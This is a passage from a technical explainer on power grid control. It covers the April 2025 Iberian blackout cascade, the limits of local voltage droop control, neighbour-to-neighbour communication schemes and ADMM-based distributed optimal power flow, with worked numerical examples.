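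Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power. On a sunny spring day with modest flows, a grid can have more reactive power than its equipment and customers absorb, which raises the voltage. Spain had three main ways of absorbing the surplus, and all of them fell short: conventional power plants, renewable plants, and shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid when voltage is high.

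Spanish rules had renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their output:

$$Q_{\text{absorbed}} = k \cdot P$$

Here $P$ is the plant's output and $k$ is a constant. Voltage doesn't appear in the formula, so the plant can't respond to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solar farm produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power). If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, and the other 10 Mvar stays on the network and pushes voltage up. The lines leaving the solar farm also carry less power, so they supply more reactive power. If the plant disconnects because voltage is too high, it stops absorbing reactive power, which raises voltage further for every plant still connected.

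Conventional plants can adjust to the voltage they measure. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, works out how many of these plants it needs for voltage control in each hour of the day, according to its own account, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). But the panel found that several large plants met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time. The rules didn't specify how plants should respond to fast changes, and a plant that missed its target faced no financial penalty.

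The voltage margin was also very small. Spain allowed its 400-kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while the upper limit elsewhere in Europe was 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the grid could be within its operating limit but no more than 5 kV below the voltage at which plants were free to disconnect. Some owners had set their relays to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Some relays also acted instantly, so a brief spike could disconnect a plant.

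### How damping the oscillations raised voltage

In the half hour before the blackout, Spain's grid went through two rounds of oscillations, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, repeated about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to power electronics in one part of southern Spain. During the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in different parts of Europe swung against each other about once every five seconds.

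Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure for damping the oscillations. They reduced Spanish exports and reconnected lines inside Spain. They also switched a direct-current line to France to a mode that held its flow constant, S&P Global reported. These measures damped the oscillations but left less power flowing over more lines, which produced more reactive power and raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some reactors when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and they now needed to reconnect them.

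Spain operated its reactors by hand, so switching one required a decision and some processing time. At 12:32, only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected. At about 12:26, the operator had also ordered another conventional plant to start, but it was expected to take an hour and a half, according to Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout*.

### The cascade

Voltage started rising quickly at 12:32. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, which also reduced the reactive power they absorbed. The panel's timeline for the next minute and a half follows.

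| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Net demand on local networks rises, partly because rooftop solar disconnects | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |
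| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France, the last connection, goes down | |

The three largest losses, totaling 2,010 MW, came within about 21 seconds. A passage from the panel's report, reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), says that voltage in Spain stayed above 110% of nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's system for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the surge that caused the blackout didn't count as a violation in Spain.

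Load shedding, an emergency defence against falling frequency, worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but the underlying problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers removed demand that had been absorbing reactive power. Load shedding can also disconnect solar panels on the same local lines.

The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. They also showed that more inertia wouldn't have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Some early commentary blamed a lack of inertia, but Red Eléctrica (2025) reported more inertia that day than ENTSO-E recommends.

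### What operators couldn't see in 2025

Visibility was still a problem in Spain. Neither the transmission operator nor the local distribution companies could monitor or control most solar installations below 1 MW. When rooftop panels disconnected, the transmission operator saw only an increase in net flows from its grid into local networks, which it could not distinguish from customers using more electricity.

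Even the investigators had trouble reconstructing what these installations did. According to pv magazine, two manufacturers of inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, volunteered combined data from their equipment. The data showed that solar panels tripped as transmission voltage rose, but the investigators could not find the cause of some disconnections because the data had gaps. Digital Substation reports that Spain and Portugal also had too few phasor measurement units to fully reconstruct the oscillations.

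Operators also couldn't reliably tell when relays would trip. The transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage on its 220-kV side, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout new expert panel report*. A reading from the 400-kV side alone wouldn't have shown exactly how close it was to tripping. Where a plant's settings differed from the rules, a model that assumed compliance would have made the plant look safer than it was.

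The panel's recommendations include both better observation and better automatic responses:

- Transmission operators should be able to see in real time how much reactive power they can still call on.
- Operators should use more phasor measurement units to detect and locate oscillations, and should study the behaviour of small solar installations that they can't observe.
- Generators should respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, wherever possible.
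- Reactors should switch automatically.
- Spain should keep its 400-kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, and grid operators should verify that generators' protection settings match what the grid needs.
- New small solar installations should be able to stay connected through short periods of high voltage.

### When a wider view stops helping

In 2011, the dangerous condition existed for at least 44 minutes before the line failed, and operators could have corrected it with generators they already had. In 2025, the Spanish operator knew voltage was a problem and had already called up an extra plant, but the plant was more than an hour from being available and the remaining shunt reactors needed manual switching. A better view of small solar plants and relay settings would have given the operator more reason to prepare, perhaps days or months earlier. Once the Granada transformer tripped, even a person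 with a perfect map and perfect measurements would have had only 22 seconds before Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

Software can work faster than people. At the usual polling interval of two to six seconds, three to nine rounds of readings could have arrived in the 19 seconds between the Granada and Badajoz disconnections. An AI with authority over the idle reactors might have connected some of them in that time, though it is unclear whether this would have been enough. It might not have needed a wide-area view, since a simple controller at each reactor could switch it on when the local voltage passed a threshold. After the Badajoz disconnection, only three seconds remained, so a central controller would have had time for at most one set of readings.

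Still, automatic local responses did harm in both cascades. In 2011, a scheme that relieved one overloaded line increased the load on Path 44. In 2025, plants protected themselves by disconnecting, which raised the voltage for those still connected. Because so many renewable plants followed the same fixed-power-factor rule, their individual responses added up. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many devices fail or do the wrong thing at once because they share a rule, a setting or software. Giving each plant more data would have made no difference as long as its control rule ignored voltage.

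A wide-area model can help find these problems before they happen if it includes more than lines and transformers. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) proposes a voltage counterpart to ordinary contingency analysis. For each possible trip, switching action or sudden change in output, the method simulates the voltage at every overvoltage relay and checks whether any relay would act before the voltage controls could respond. In tests on four standard networks and a 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the mechanism of the Spanish cascade, the method flagged every event that led to another trip within the relays' time window. On the standard networks, it also found fast reactive power adjustments that prevented the trips in every case where it classed such adjustments as feasible.

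To run this check, an operator needs a model of the network, its controls and its relay settings, but the fast response can be entirely local. The operator can keep the full model in a planning office or control room and use it to choose and test the settings, while devices in the field act on the voltage they measure.

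## What controllers can do with local measurements alone

A device that acts only on its own measurements responds quickly and keeps working when communications fail. How well it does its job depends on how much those measurements reveal about the rest of the grid. Frequency reveals enough for generators to share the work of balancing supply and demand without exchanging messages. Voltage reveals much less, and in some conditions a broad class of local voltage rules will leave a grid outside its limits even though the equipment already connected could bring it back.

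### Frequency as a shared signal

When a power plant fails, every generator in the interconnection soon measures nearly the same drop in frequency. Under 5% droop, each generator with room to spare raises its output by the same fraction of its capacity, so the generators split the missing power in proportion to their size. If they have to replace $P_{\text{lost}}$ megawatts between them, and customers' demand doesn't change, the frequency settles at

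$$f = 60 - 3\,\frac{P_{\text{lost}}}{\sum P_{\max}}$$

For example, three generators of 600, 300 and 100 MW might have to replace 50 MW of supply lost from a fourth. Frequency falls by 0.15 hertz, and they add 30, 15 and 5 MW respectively, each without any information about the others.

This only works because each governor tolerates a small deviation from 60 hertz. If two governors were both set to restore exactly 60 hertz, but one's meter read slightly high and the other's slightly low, the first would keep cutting output and the second would keep raising it until one of them hit a limit. With droop, the same meter errors cause only a small, fixed difference in output.

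Restoring the frequency is the job of secondary control, which uses the area control error (ACE) to settle who should do the restoring. ACE is an area's unscheduled net outflow minus the support it owes at the current frequency, which depends on its bias setting $B$. Suppose an interconnection has two areas. When frequency drops by 0.1 hertz, governors in West add 50 MW and those in East add 150 MW, and each area has set $B$ to match (−50 and −150 MW per 0.1 hertz). East then loses a 200 MW plant. Frequency falls to 59.9 hertz, and West's extra 50 MW flows across the border. The two control centres calculate

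$$\text{ACE}_{\text{West}} = 50 - 50 = 0, \qquad \text{ACE}_{\text{East}} = -50 - 150 = -200$$

West's control centre leaves its generators alone, and East's raises output by exactly the amount East lost. Neither needs to know which plant failed. This works only if $B$ is set correctly. If West had set it to −40, its ACE would be +10 MW, and its control centre would start withdrawing the extra power that East still needed.

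Engineers call this tie-line bias control, and according to NERC's *Standard BAL-001-2* (2013), every North American interconnection with more than one balancing authority uses it. It is local only at the level of a whole area, because the control centre needs readings from every line that crosses the area's border. NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1, for RM16-13 NOPR* requires the centre to collect these readings at least every six seconds. NERC allows much more time for correcting an imbalance, letting ACE stay outside its limit for up to 30 minutes in a row.

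A central body can also supervise local controllers without sending them commands. In Texas, under Texas RE's *BAL-001-TRE-3*, the balancing authority scores each generator's response to past frequency disturbances and updates a 12-month average every month. Wrong governor settings should show up in a generator's score, even though the governor operates on its own.

### Why voltage is harder

Most research on local voltage control concerns distribution feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to customers. Rooftop solar tends to raise the voltage on these lines, and electric cars tend to lower it. The inverters on solar panels and batteries can counter this by absorbing or supplying reactive power. Engineers usually have them follow a droop curve, as governors do. The inverter exchanges no reactive power while its local voltage is close to nominal, supplies more as voltage falls,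 and absorbs more as voltage rises. Even this simple rule is better than the fixed power factor of Spain's renewable plants in 2025, which did not respond to voltage.

Unlike frequency, voltage differs from bus to bus, and reactive power injected at one bus affects all the others to varying degrees. Kekatos, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Voltage Regulation Algorithms for Multiphase Power Distribution Grids*, note that this makes it hard to guarantee voltage limits with local methods alone. Designers therefore often settle for an easier goal, such as reducing the average deviation from nominal. A bus with a normal voltage may also be the only one with reactive power to spare for a neighbour whose voltage is outside its limits, but its controller can't tell this from local measurements.

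### A feeder that droop can't fix

In 2016, Cavraro, Bolognani and colleagues proved that this problem affects a large class of local rules (*The value of communication in the voltage regulation problem*). Their counterexample is a feeder with four buses in a row: a substation, a small generator (bus 1), a load (bus 2) and another small generator (bus 3).

Some invented numbers make it concrete. Voltages and reactive power are in "per unit", meaning multiples of a reference value, so a voltage of 1 is nominal. The substation stays at 1, and the acceptable range is 0.95 to 1.05. Each of the three lines has a reactance of 0.1. The load draws 0.7 of reactive power, generator 1 can supply up to 0.8, and generator 3 can supply only 0.1. If $q_1$ and $q_3$ are the amounts the generators supply, the voltages are approximately

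$$v_1 = 1 + 0.1\,(q_1 - 0.7 + q_3)$$
$$v_2 = 1 + 0.1\,q_1 + 0.2\,(q_3 - 0.7)$$
$$v_3 = 1 + 0.1\,q_1 - 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.3\,q_3$$

The wiring determines the coefficients. Reactive power from bus 3 raises the voltage at bus 3 by 0.3 times its amount, because it crosses three lines on the way to the substation. It raises the voltage at bus 1 by only 0.1 times its amount, because the two buses' paths to the substation share one line.

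Suppose both generators follow a droop curve that starts at 0.98 and reaches full output at 0.95. Bus 3 is well below 0.95, so generator 3 supplies all it has. That leaves $v_1 = 0.94 + 0.1q_1$, while the droop curve requires

$$q_1 = 0.8 \times \frac{0.98 - v_1}{0.03}$$

Solving the two equations gives $q_1 \approx 0.29$ and $v_1 \approx 0.969$. Generator 1 measures an acceptable voltage and stays at this operating point, with almost two-thirds of its capacity unused. The voltage stays at about 0.919 at bus 3 and about 0.909 at the load, both well below the limit.

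The feeder has enough reactive power to fix this. If generator 1 supplied 0.8, the three voltages would be 1.02, 0.96 and 0.97, all in range. But generator 1 would then measure 1.02, and at that voltage its curve sets its reactive power to zero.

### The proof, and which rules it covers

The proof covers rules that set a generator's next output from its current output and its own voltage:

$$q(t+1) = g\big(q(t), v(t)\big)$$

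The rule $g$ has to meet four conditions. It must change continuously with voltage, and a higher voltage must never make a generator supply more. At a voltage of 1, a generator that supplies nothing must continue to supply nothing. If two generators with the same rule measure the same voltage but have different outputs, the rule must bring their outputs closer together. Ordinary droop curves meet these conditions, and so do versions that move only part of the way toward the curve at each step.

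Together, these conditions imply that the output at which a generator settles depends only on its voltage. This settled output, $F(v)$, never increases with voltage, and $F(1) = 0$. So a generator that settles at a voltage of 1 or higher supplies no reactive power.

In the example, subtracting the equation for $v_3$ from the one for $v_1$ gives

$$v_1 - v_3 = 0.07 - 0.2\,q_3 \geq 0.05$$

because generator 3 can supply at most 0.1. To get bus 3 up to 0.95, bus 1 must therefore be at 1.00 or higher. But generator 1 supplies nothing at such a voltage, and without its help, $v_1$ can't exceed 0.94. That is a contradiction, so no rule in the class can bring bus 3 into range.

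The result doesn't depend on these particular reactances. With line reactances $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$, a voltage tolerance of $\delta$ either side of nominal, and a limit of $q_{3,\max}$ on generator 3, every rule in the class fails if the load draws

$$\frac{\delta + (L_2 + L_3)\,q_{3,\max}}{L_2}$$

and a solution exists as long as generator 1 can supply at least $(\delta + L_3\, q_{3,\max})/L_2$. With the numbers above, these come to 0.7 and 0.6. A journal version of the work, Bolognani, Carli and colleagues (2019), in *On the Need for Communication for Voltage Regulation of Power Distribution Grids*, states the result for "a very general class" of local controllers that includes most of those in grid codes.

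### Possible ways out

Giving generator 1 a higher target, say 1.02, can solve this particular case, although it violates the condition at a voltage of 1. The same target would not also work in the mirror image, where equipment at bus 2 injects 0.7 of reactive power and the generators have to absorb it. Generator 1 must supply at least 0.6 while measuring 1.00 or more in the first case, and absorb at least 0.6 while measuring 1.00 or less in the second. No rule that makes the generator supply less as voltage rises can do both, whatever its target. An operator could change the target whenever conditions change, but then someone with a wider view is sending the generator information.

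Integral controllers are a more serious exception to the 2016 proof. They keep adjusting their output for as long as the voltage is wrong, so they can settle at many different outputs for the same voltage, which the proof doesn't cover. Still, two simple versions fail on this feeder. If generator 1 adjusts only until its own voltage is back in range, it stops at an output of 0.1, with bus 3 at 0.90. If it adjusts until its voltage is exactly 1.00, bus 3 just reaches 0.95. But if the load rises to 0.75, bus 3 drops to 0.945, although an output of 0.8 would still bring the whole feeder into range.

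The argument depends on the limits on reactive power. Without them, generator 3 could hold up its own voltage. Kekatos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited reactive power, a local integral rule brings every bus to its nominal voltage if the adjustments are small enough. They also find that, in the same setting, a bus can calculate the right output directly if it measures the active power on its own lines and knows each line's ratio of resistance to reactance.

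Analysis of three-phase feeders shows another way a local rule can go wrong. Injecting reactive power into one phase can lower the voltage on another, so a controller that responds to low voltage on its own phase may make another phase's voltage worse.

### Settling down

A local rule also has to settle, which the example has so far assumed. If both generators jumped straight to the output on their droop curves at every step, generator 1 would supply 0.8, measure 1.02, drop to zero, measure about 0.93, and jump back to 0.8, repeating this cycle indefinitely. Moving only a tenth of the way toward the curve at each step avoids this.

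A flatter curve also avoids it, but then the generator responds less to a given voltage error. To settle while jumping to the curve, generator 1 would have to spread its 0.8 of output over more than 0.08 of voltage instead of 0.03. If the curve still started at 0.98, bus 3 would end up at about 0.91, even lower than before. In *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks*, Zhou, Farivar and colleagues identify this trade-off as a fundamental limitation of rules that jump to the curve.

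Long feeders make the problem worse, because many devices share the same stretch of line and their adjustments add up. Zhang, Domínguez-García and Tse (2013), in *A Local Control Approach to Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks*, studied a local integral rule with unlimited reactive power on three standard test feeders. Their stability condition held for the 8-bus and 34-bus feeders but failed for the 123-bus feeder, which had the longest chain of buses. On the 34-bus feeder, the rule stopped settling once demand reached three times its normal level. They proved that on a line of identical segments, the range of power flows that meets the condition shrinks toward zero as the line gets longer.

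### What happened on a real feeder

Ortmann, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Distributed Peer-to-Peer Optimal Voltage Control with Minimal Model Requirements*, tested local droop on a 400-volt feeder at the Technical University of Denmark. A battery at the far end fed in 10 kilowatts through a thin cable, which pushed the voltage at the battery above the limit. Two solar inverters and a 15-kilowatt load sat between the battery and the substation. They kept the panels' active power at zero to make the test repeatable, but the inverters could still supply or absorb reactive power.

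All three devices used a droop curve recommended by the IEEE, the engineering standards body. The battery absorbed as much reactive power as it could, but its voltage stayed too high. Neither solar inverter measured an overvoltage, so neither helped. One of them even supplied reactive power for a while, which raised the battery's voltage further. The test was designed to expose this weakness, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs on ordinary feeders. But it shows that the problem isn't an artefact of simplified equations.

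### What neighbours need to tell each other

A small amount of communication closes the gap. Cavraro and colleagues have each generator keep two kinds of running total. The first grows while the generator's voltage is out of range. The second grows while the output required of the generator is beyond what it can deliver, and the generator sends this total to its neighbours. Two generators are neighbours if no other generator lies on the path between them.

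On the four-bus feeder, generator 3 measures a low voltage and increases its output until it reaches its limit of 0.1. Its voltage is still too low, so its second total, $\mu_3$, starts to grow. Generator 1 receives $\mu_3$ and supplies

$$q_1 = \frac{\mu_3}{L_2 + L_3} = 5\mu_3$$

even though its own voltage gives it no reason to. The process settles when $\mu_3$ reaches 0.12. Generator 1 then supplies 0.6, and the generator buses are at 1.00 and 0.95. The only part of the network map it needs is the reactance between itself and its neighbour, which is 0.2.

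But the load bus, bus 2, ends up at 0.94, just out of range. The method enforces limits only where a generator measures the voltage, and nobody measures it at bus 2. Raising the generators' lower limit to 0.96 would fix this, because generator 1 would then supply 0.7 and the load bus would reach 0.95. To choose that margin, though, a designer has to know roughly where the load is and how large it can get.

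Ortmann and colleagues used a version of this method on the Danish feeder, and it brought every measured voltage into range. The battery reached its limit first and passed its total to the nearer solar inverter. When that inverter reached its limit, it passed the request to the other one. The devices adjusted their outputs every 10 seconds without a central computer or shared clock, and about 40 rounds of messages were enough to settle each adjustment.

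Each device knew only its electrical distance to its neighbours. It might not need to be told which devices those are, since Ortmann and colleagues note that devices can identify their neighbours from correlations between voltage measurements. Controllers that share measurements may therefore be able to reconstruct part of the map even if it is withheld from them.

The arrangement can be slow to recover from an overvoltage. When the researchers created one that no combination of outputs could fix, the battery's total kept growing. After they removed the cause, all the devices stayed at their limits for several minutes while the total came back down. A central controller could have stopped adding to the total as soon as every device reached its limit, but here no device could detect that the others had reached theirs.

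Larger feeders also need many more messages. In simulations, going from 3 devices to 100 raised the number of message rounds per adjustment from 35 to almost 20,000, although the number of adjustments rose only from 46 to 61. At one adjustment every 10 seconds, each of 20,000 rounds would have to finish in half a millisecond. Stopping early can greatly reduce the number of rounds without adding many adjustments. With 30 devices, capping the rounds at 1,000 per adjustment, instead of about 14,500, raised the number of adjustments only from 51 to 67. But with only one round per adjustment, 30 devices needed more than 30,000 adjustments.

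### Two bits at a time

*Voltage Control Using Limited Communication* (Magnússon, Qu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which each bus sends its neighbours only two bits per round. One bit indicates whether the output the bus needs is above its upper limit, and the other indicates whether it is below its lower limit. The neighbours keep their own copies of the running totals and move them up or down by a fixed step, so the buses don't have to send the totals.

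The researchers simulated a 56-bus feeder with voltage limits 5% above and below nominal. Voltages came into range after about 400 rounds, by which time each bus had sent 800 bits (about a hundred characters of plain text). Reactive power took about 1,200 rounds to come within the devices' limits. Since real devices can't exceed their limits even temporarily, the researchers also tested a version that caps each output. When they randomly changed the power at each bus by up to 25% every 500 rounds, this version brought the voltages back into range each time, though they couldn't prove that it always would.

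The method is guaranteed to get within any chosen distance of a solution in a finite number of rounds. But the guarantee requires step sizes so small that the method becomes very slow, and the 400-round result used much larger ones. Calculating the guaranteed step sizes also takes a model of the entire feeder. An engineer can do this once and then give each controller a single number, so the controllers don't need their own copies of the model.

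Repeated exchanges like these can also solve larger problems, including finding the cheapest way to run a grid.

### How much communication adds on an ordinary day

The impossibility result shows that bad cases exist, but not how much performance local control loses the rest of the time. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence from a simulation of the University of California, San Diego campus grid. Their model had 49 buses, 13 of which had solar inverters that controlled voltage. They calculated the best inverter outputs for many combinations of supply and demand, using full knowledge of the network. They then trained neural networks on 22 days of data to imitate those outputs from the voltages available to each inverter, and tested them on a later day.

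The cost measure combines voltage deviations with the power lost through reactive power flows. The table shows how much each arrangement reduced this cost compared with no control.

| What each inverter sees | Reduction in total cost |
|---|---|
| Its own voltage | 67.5% |
| Voltages in its own small group of inverters | 68.1% |
| Voltages in larger, overlapping groups | 69.6% |
| Voltages at all 13 inverters | 70.6% |
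| Full optimisation with data from the whole network | 80.8% |

Local control captured more than four-fifths of the achievable improvement, and sharing voltages among all 13 inverters added only about three percentage points. Missing measurements contribute a lot to the remaining gap. Even with full communication, the inverters had no readings from the other buses, while the full optimisation used the whole network. The inverters also exchanged readings only once per decision, rather than refining an answer over many rounds as in the Danish test. The researchers also restricted the shape of the rules the controllers could learn, to guarantee that the controllers would settle, and this probably reduced accuracy somewhat.

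A local controller can't match the full optimisation because the same voltage at one bus can require different outputs, depending on conditions elsewhere. At best, it can learn roughly an average response. This is consistent with the impossibility result, since a rule that works well on average can still leave a bus's voltage out of range when it matters most.

Even the inverters that measured only their own voltage were trained on solutions for the whole network, so they may perform worse if the network differs greatly from the one used in training.

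### General limits of decentralised control

Control theorists found limits on decentralised control long before solar inverters. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem with two controllers. The first measures a random number and can shift it, with a penalty proportional to the square of the shift. The second measures the shifted number with random noise and tries to cancel it, with a penalty equal to the square of whatever remains. For problems of this type with a single controller that retains all its measurements, the best rule is linear, meaning that each action is proportional to an estimate. Witsenhausen proved that the best rules for his two controllers are not linear.

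For example, suppose the number has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and each shift adds a penalty of 0.04 times its square. The best pair of linear rules gives an average total penalty of about 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every number to the nearer of +5 and −5, the second can almost always tell which it was and cancel it, and the average falls to about 0.40. The first controller is using its action to send a message, which makes the best decentralised rules hard to find. Cutting the communication links between two controllers therefore doesn't necessarily stop them from communicating. If both act on the same grid, one can send signals by changing something that the other measures.

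Decentralised fixed modes, which Shih-Ho Wang and Edward Davison described in 1973, are a stricter limit. A mode is a pattern in which a system's disturbances grow, shrink or oscillate. If controller $i$ acts through $B_i$, measures through $C_i$ and has adjustable settings $K_i$, the modes of the controlled system are the eigenvalues of

$$A + \sum_i B_i K_i C_i$$

where $A$ describes how the system behaves on its own. A mode is fixed if it stays the same for every choice of settings. If a fixed mode grows over time, no set of linear local controllers with constant settings can stabilise the system, even if each of them has a memory.

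In the simplest case, one controller can influence a growing disturbance but can't measure it, and another can measure it but can't influence it. A single controller with both abilities could easily stop the disturbance, and so could the first controller if the second sent it readings. A power grid would have this problem if only meters in one region could detect an oscillation and only generators in another could damp it.

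### Speed and lost messages

Local control also has practical advantages. Ortmann and colleagues point out that it has no single point of failure and no communication delay, and that owners can connect new devices without reconfiguring the old ones. Cavraro, Singh and Bernstein write in *Emergency Voltage Regulation in Power Systems via Ripple-Type Control* that central dispatch of a large power system may run only every few minutes because of the communication and computation it requires. Devices may also be installed before there is a communication network to coordinate them. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2013 that California had 2,900 MW of distributed generation, but that most of its distribution networks had no real-time two-way link to those generators. However, identical local rules carry the risk of common-mode failure seen in Spain.

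Controllers that rely on messages need a way to handle lost ones. In the Danish test, each device waited until it had heard from all its neighbours before starting the next round, so a broken link could have held up the whole group. Other methods tolerate some failures. In *An Optimal and Distributed Method for Voltage Regulation in Power Distribution Systems*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2012) tested their method with failed links on feeders of up to 123 buses and found it robust.

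The best fallback for a device that loses contact depends on what happens next. Suppose the link on the four-bus feeder fails while generator 1 is supplying 0.6 and generator 3 is supplying 0.1. If both switch to the droop curve, the voltage at bus 3 falls from 0.95 to 0.919. If they hold their last outputs instead, nothing changes at first. But if the load then switches off, the generators keep supplying the same reactive power, and the voltage at bus 3 rises to 1.09, well above the limit. Under droop, they would have cut their output as the voltage rose.

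## Distributed optimal power flow without a shared map

Neighbours that exchange a few numbers can keep voltages within limits and also work out how much each power plant should produce. Finding the cheapest generator settings that respect the network's physics and limits is called optimal power flow (OPF). Grid operators usually solve it centrally, with a map of the whole network. But several regions can solve it together without sharing their parts of the map, and on large test grids the resulting cost is usually within about 1% of the central solution's.

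### The problem and where to cut it

In the DC approximation, which ignores losses and reactive power, OPF means choosing generation $p$ and voltage angles $\theta$ to minimise total cost

$$\min_{p,\,\theta}\ \sum_i c_i(p_i)$$

subject to

$$p_i - d_i = \sum_j \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}, \qquad \left|\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{x_{ij}}\right| \le F_{ij}, \qquad p_i^{\min} \le p_i \le p_i^{\max}$$

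Here $c_i$ is the cost of generation at bus $i$, $d_i$ is demand there, and $x_{ij}$ and $F_{ij}$ are the reactance and limit of the line from $i$ to $j$. The first constraint requires any power a bus produces beyond its own demand to leave over its lines. The full alternating-current (AC) version adds reactive power and voltage limits, and its flow equations are nonlinear. According to *Bridging Data-Driven and Model-Based Methods* (2026), simplified versions such as DC OPF are widely used because they need less computing.

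One reason to split up the problem is institutional. *Automating Reformulation for Parallel ADMM* (2026) notes that large power systems often span regions whose operators can't freely exchange sensitive data.

Almost all the constraints involve only one region's equipment. The exceptions are the constraints on tie lines, which connect regions. The flow on a tie line depends on the angles at both ends, and each region controls only one of them. The standard solution is to give each region its own copy of the angle at the far end and require the copies to match. A region then needs the reactance and limit of each of its tie lines, but no model of the network beyond them.

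*A Benchmark Library for Distributed Power System Analysis and Optimization* (Hasanzadeh and Kargarian, 2025) divides a 9,241-bus model of the European grid into 18 regions. Only 197 of the model's more than 16,000 lines connect different regions, so the regions have few values to agree on.

### One round of ADMM

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is a widely used way to make the copies match. Each round has four steps:

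1. Each region solves its own OPF with two extra terms in the cost. One puts a price on the values at its border, and the other is a penalty for moving away from the values agreed in the last round.
2. Each region sends its new border values to its neighbours.
3. The neighbours average their values, and the averages become the new agreed values.
4. Each region adjusts its prices in proportion to the gap between its own values and the averages.

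In symbols, region $r$ calculates

$$x_r \leftarrow \arg\min_{x_r \in \mathcal{X}_r}\; f_r(x_r) + \lambda_r^\top (A_r x_r - z) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert A_r x_r - z\rVert^2$$

and, once the neighbours have averaged their values to get a new $z$,

$$\lambda_r \leftarrow \lambda_r + \rho\,(A_r x_r - z)$$

where $x_r$ is everything the region decides, $f_r$ is its generation cost, $\mathcal{X}_r$ is the set of choices that satisfy its own constraints, and $A_r$ picks out the border values. The agreed values are $z$, the prices are $\lambda_r$, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty.

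The process should stop when the neighbours' values nearly match and the agreed values have nearly stopped changing. In *Enabling Distributed Optimization in Large-Scale Power Systems*, Guo, Hug and Tonguz (2016) also required power to balance at every bus. In their tests, the voltages matched to within the tolerance before the power balanced, because a small voltage error can cause a large flow error. For example, if one unit of power is 100 MW, a voltage angle error of 0.06 degrees changes the flow on a line with a reactance of 0.01 per unit by about 10 MW.

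### A two-region example

Suppose an extra megawatt-hour costs \$50 to produce in region A and \$70 in region B. Each megawatt that A exports to B raises A's marginal cost by \$0.10 and lowers B's by the same amount. A planner who knew both cost curves would increase the transfer until the marginal costs were equal, at 100 MW and \$60. This saves \$1,000 an hour compared with no trade.

ADMM reaches the same answer without that planner. Because a single tie line connects the regions, they can bargain over the transfer directly instead of over angles. They start with an agreed transfer $z$ of 0, a price $p$ of 0 and a penalty of 0.1. In each round, A chooses an export $a$ and B chooses an import $b$ that satisfy

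$$50 + 0.1a + 0.1(a - z) = p, \qquad 70 - 0.1b = p + 0.1(b - z)$$

At a price of zero, both regions would rather buy than sell. A proposes to import 250 MW, which counts as an export of −250 MW, and B proposes to import 350 MW. The average of −250 and 350 is 50 MW. The price rises by 0.1 times half the difference between them, or \$30.

| Round | A's proposed export (MW) | B's proposed import (MW) | Agreed transfer (MW) | New price (\$/MWh) |
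|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −250 | 350 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | −75 | 225 | 75 | 45 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 162.5 | 87.5 | 52.50 |
| 4 | 56.25 | 131.25 | 93.75 | 56.25 |

Each round halves the remaining error. After 11 rounds, the proposals are less than 1 MW apart, and the agreed transfer is 99.95 MW at a price of \$59.97.

The regions together compute the plan a central planner would, without any party holding the whole map. When the process ends, each region's plan satisfies its own constraints and the border values match, so the combined plan satisfies every constraint in the central problem. Both regions also have the same price at the border, so shifting production from one to the other wouldn't save money. In DC OPF with ordinary rising costs, these conditions prove that the plan is the cheapest possible. An AI could do region A's share of the work with a map that extends only to the far end of A's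 tie lines.

The penalty has to be a sensible size, though. With a penalty of 10 instead of 0.1, the two proposals are only 0.12 MW apart after two rounds, but the transfer they agree on, about 2 MW, is wrong. The large penalty keeps each region close to the last agreed value. If the regions stopped as soon as their values matched, they would miss about 96% of the possible savings.

### Why the proof fails for full AC power flow

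The proof that ADMM finds the cheapest plan relies on the problem being convex. In a convex problem, any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, and a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. AC OPF has neither property. If both ends of a line without losses are at nominal voltage, for example, the line carries

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)}{x_{ij}}$$

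Angle differences of 30 and 150 degrees give the same power flow, but their average, 90 degrees, gives twice as much. Operators wouldn't allow a difference of 150 degrees, but the equations are also nonlinear within the normal range, so averaging two regions' voltages can upset the power balance in both.

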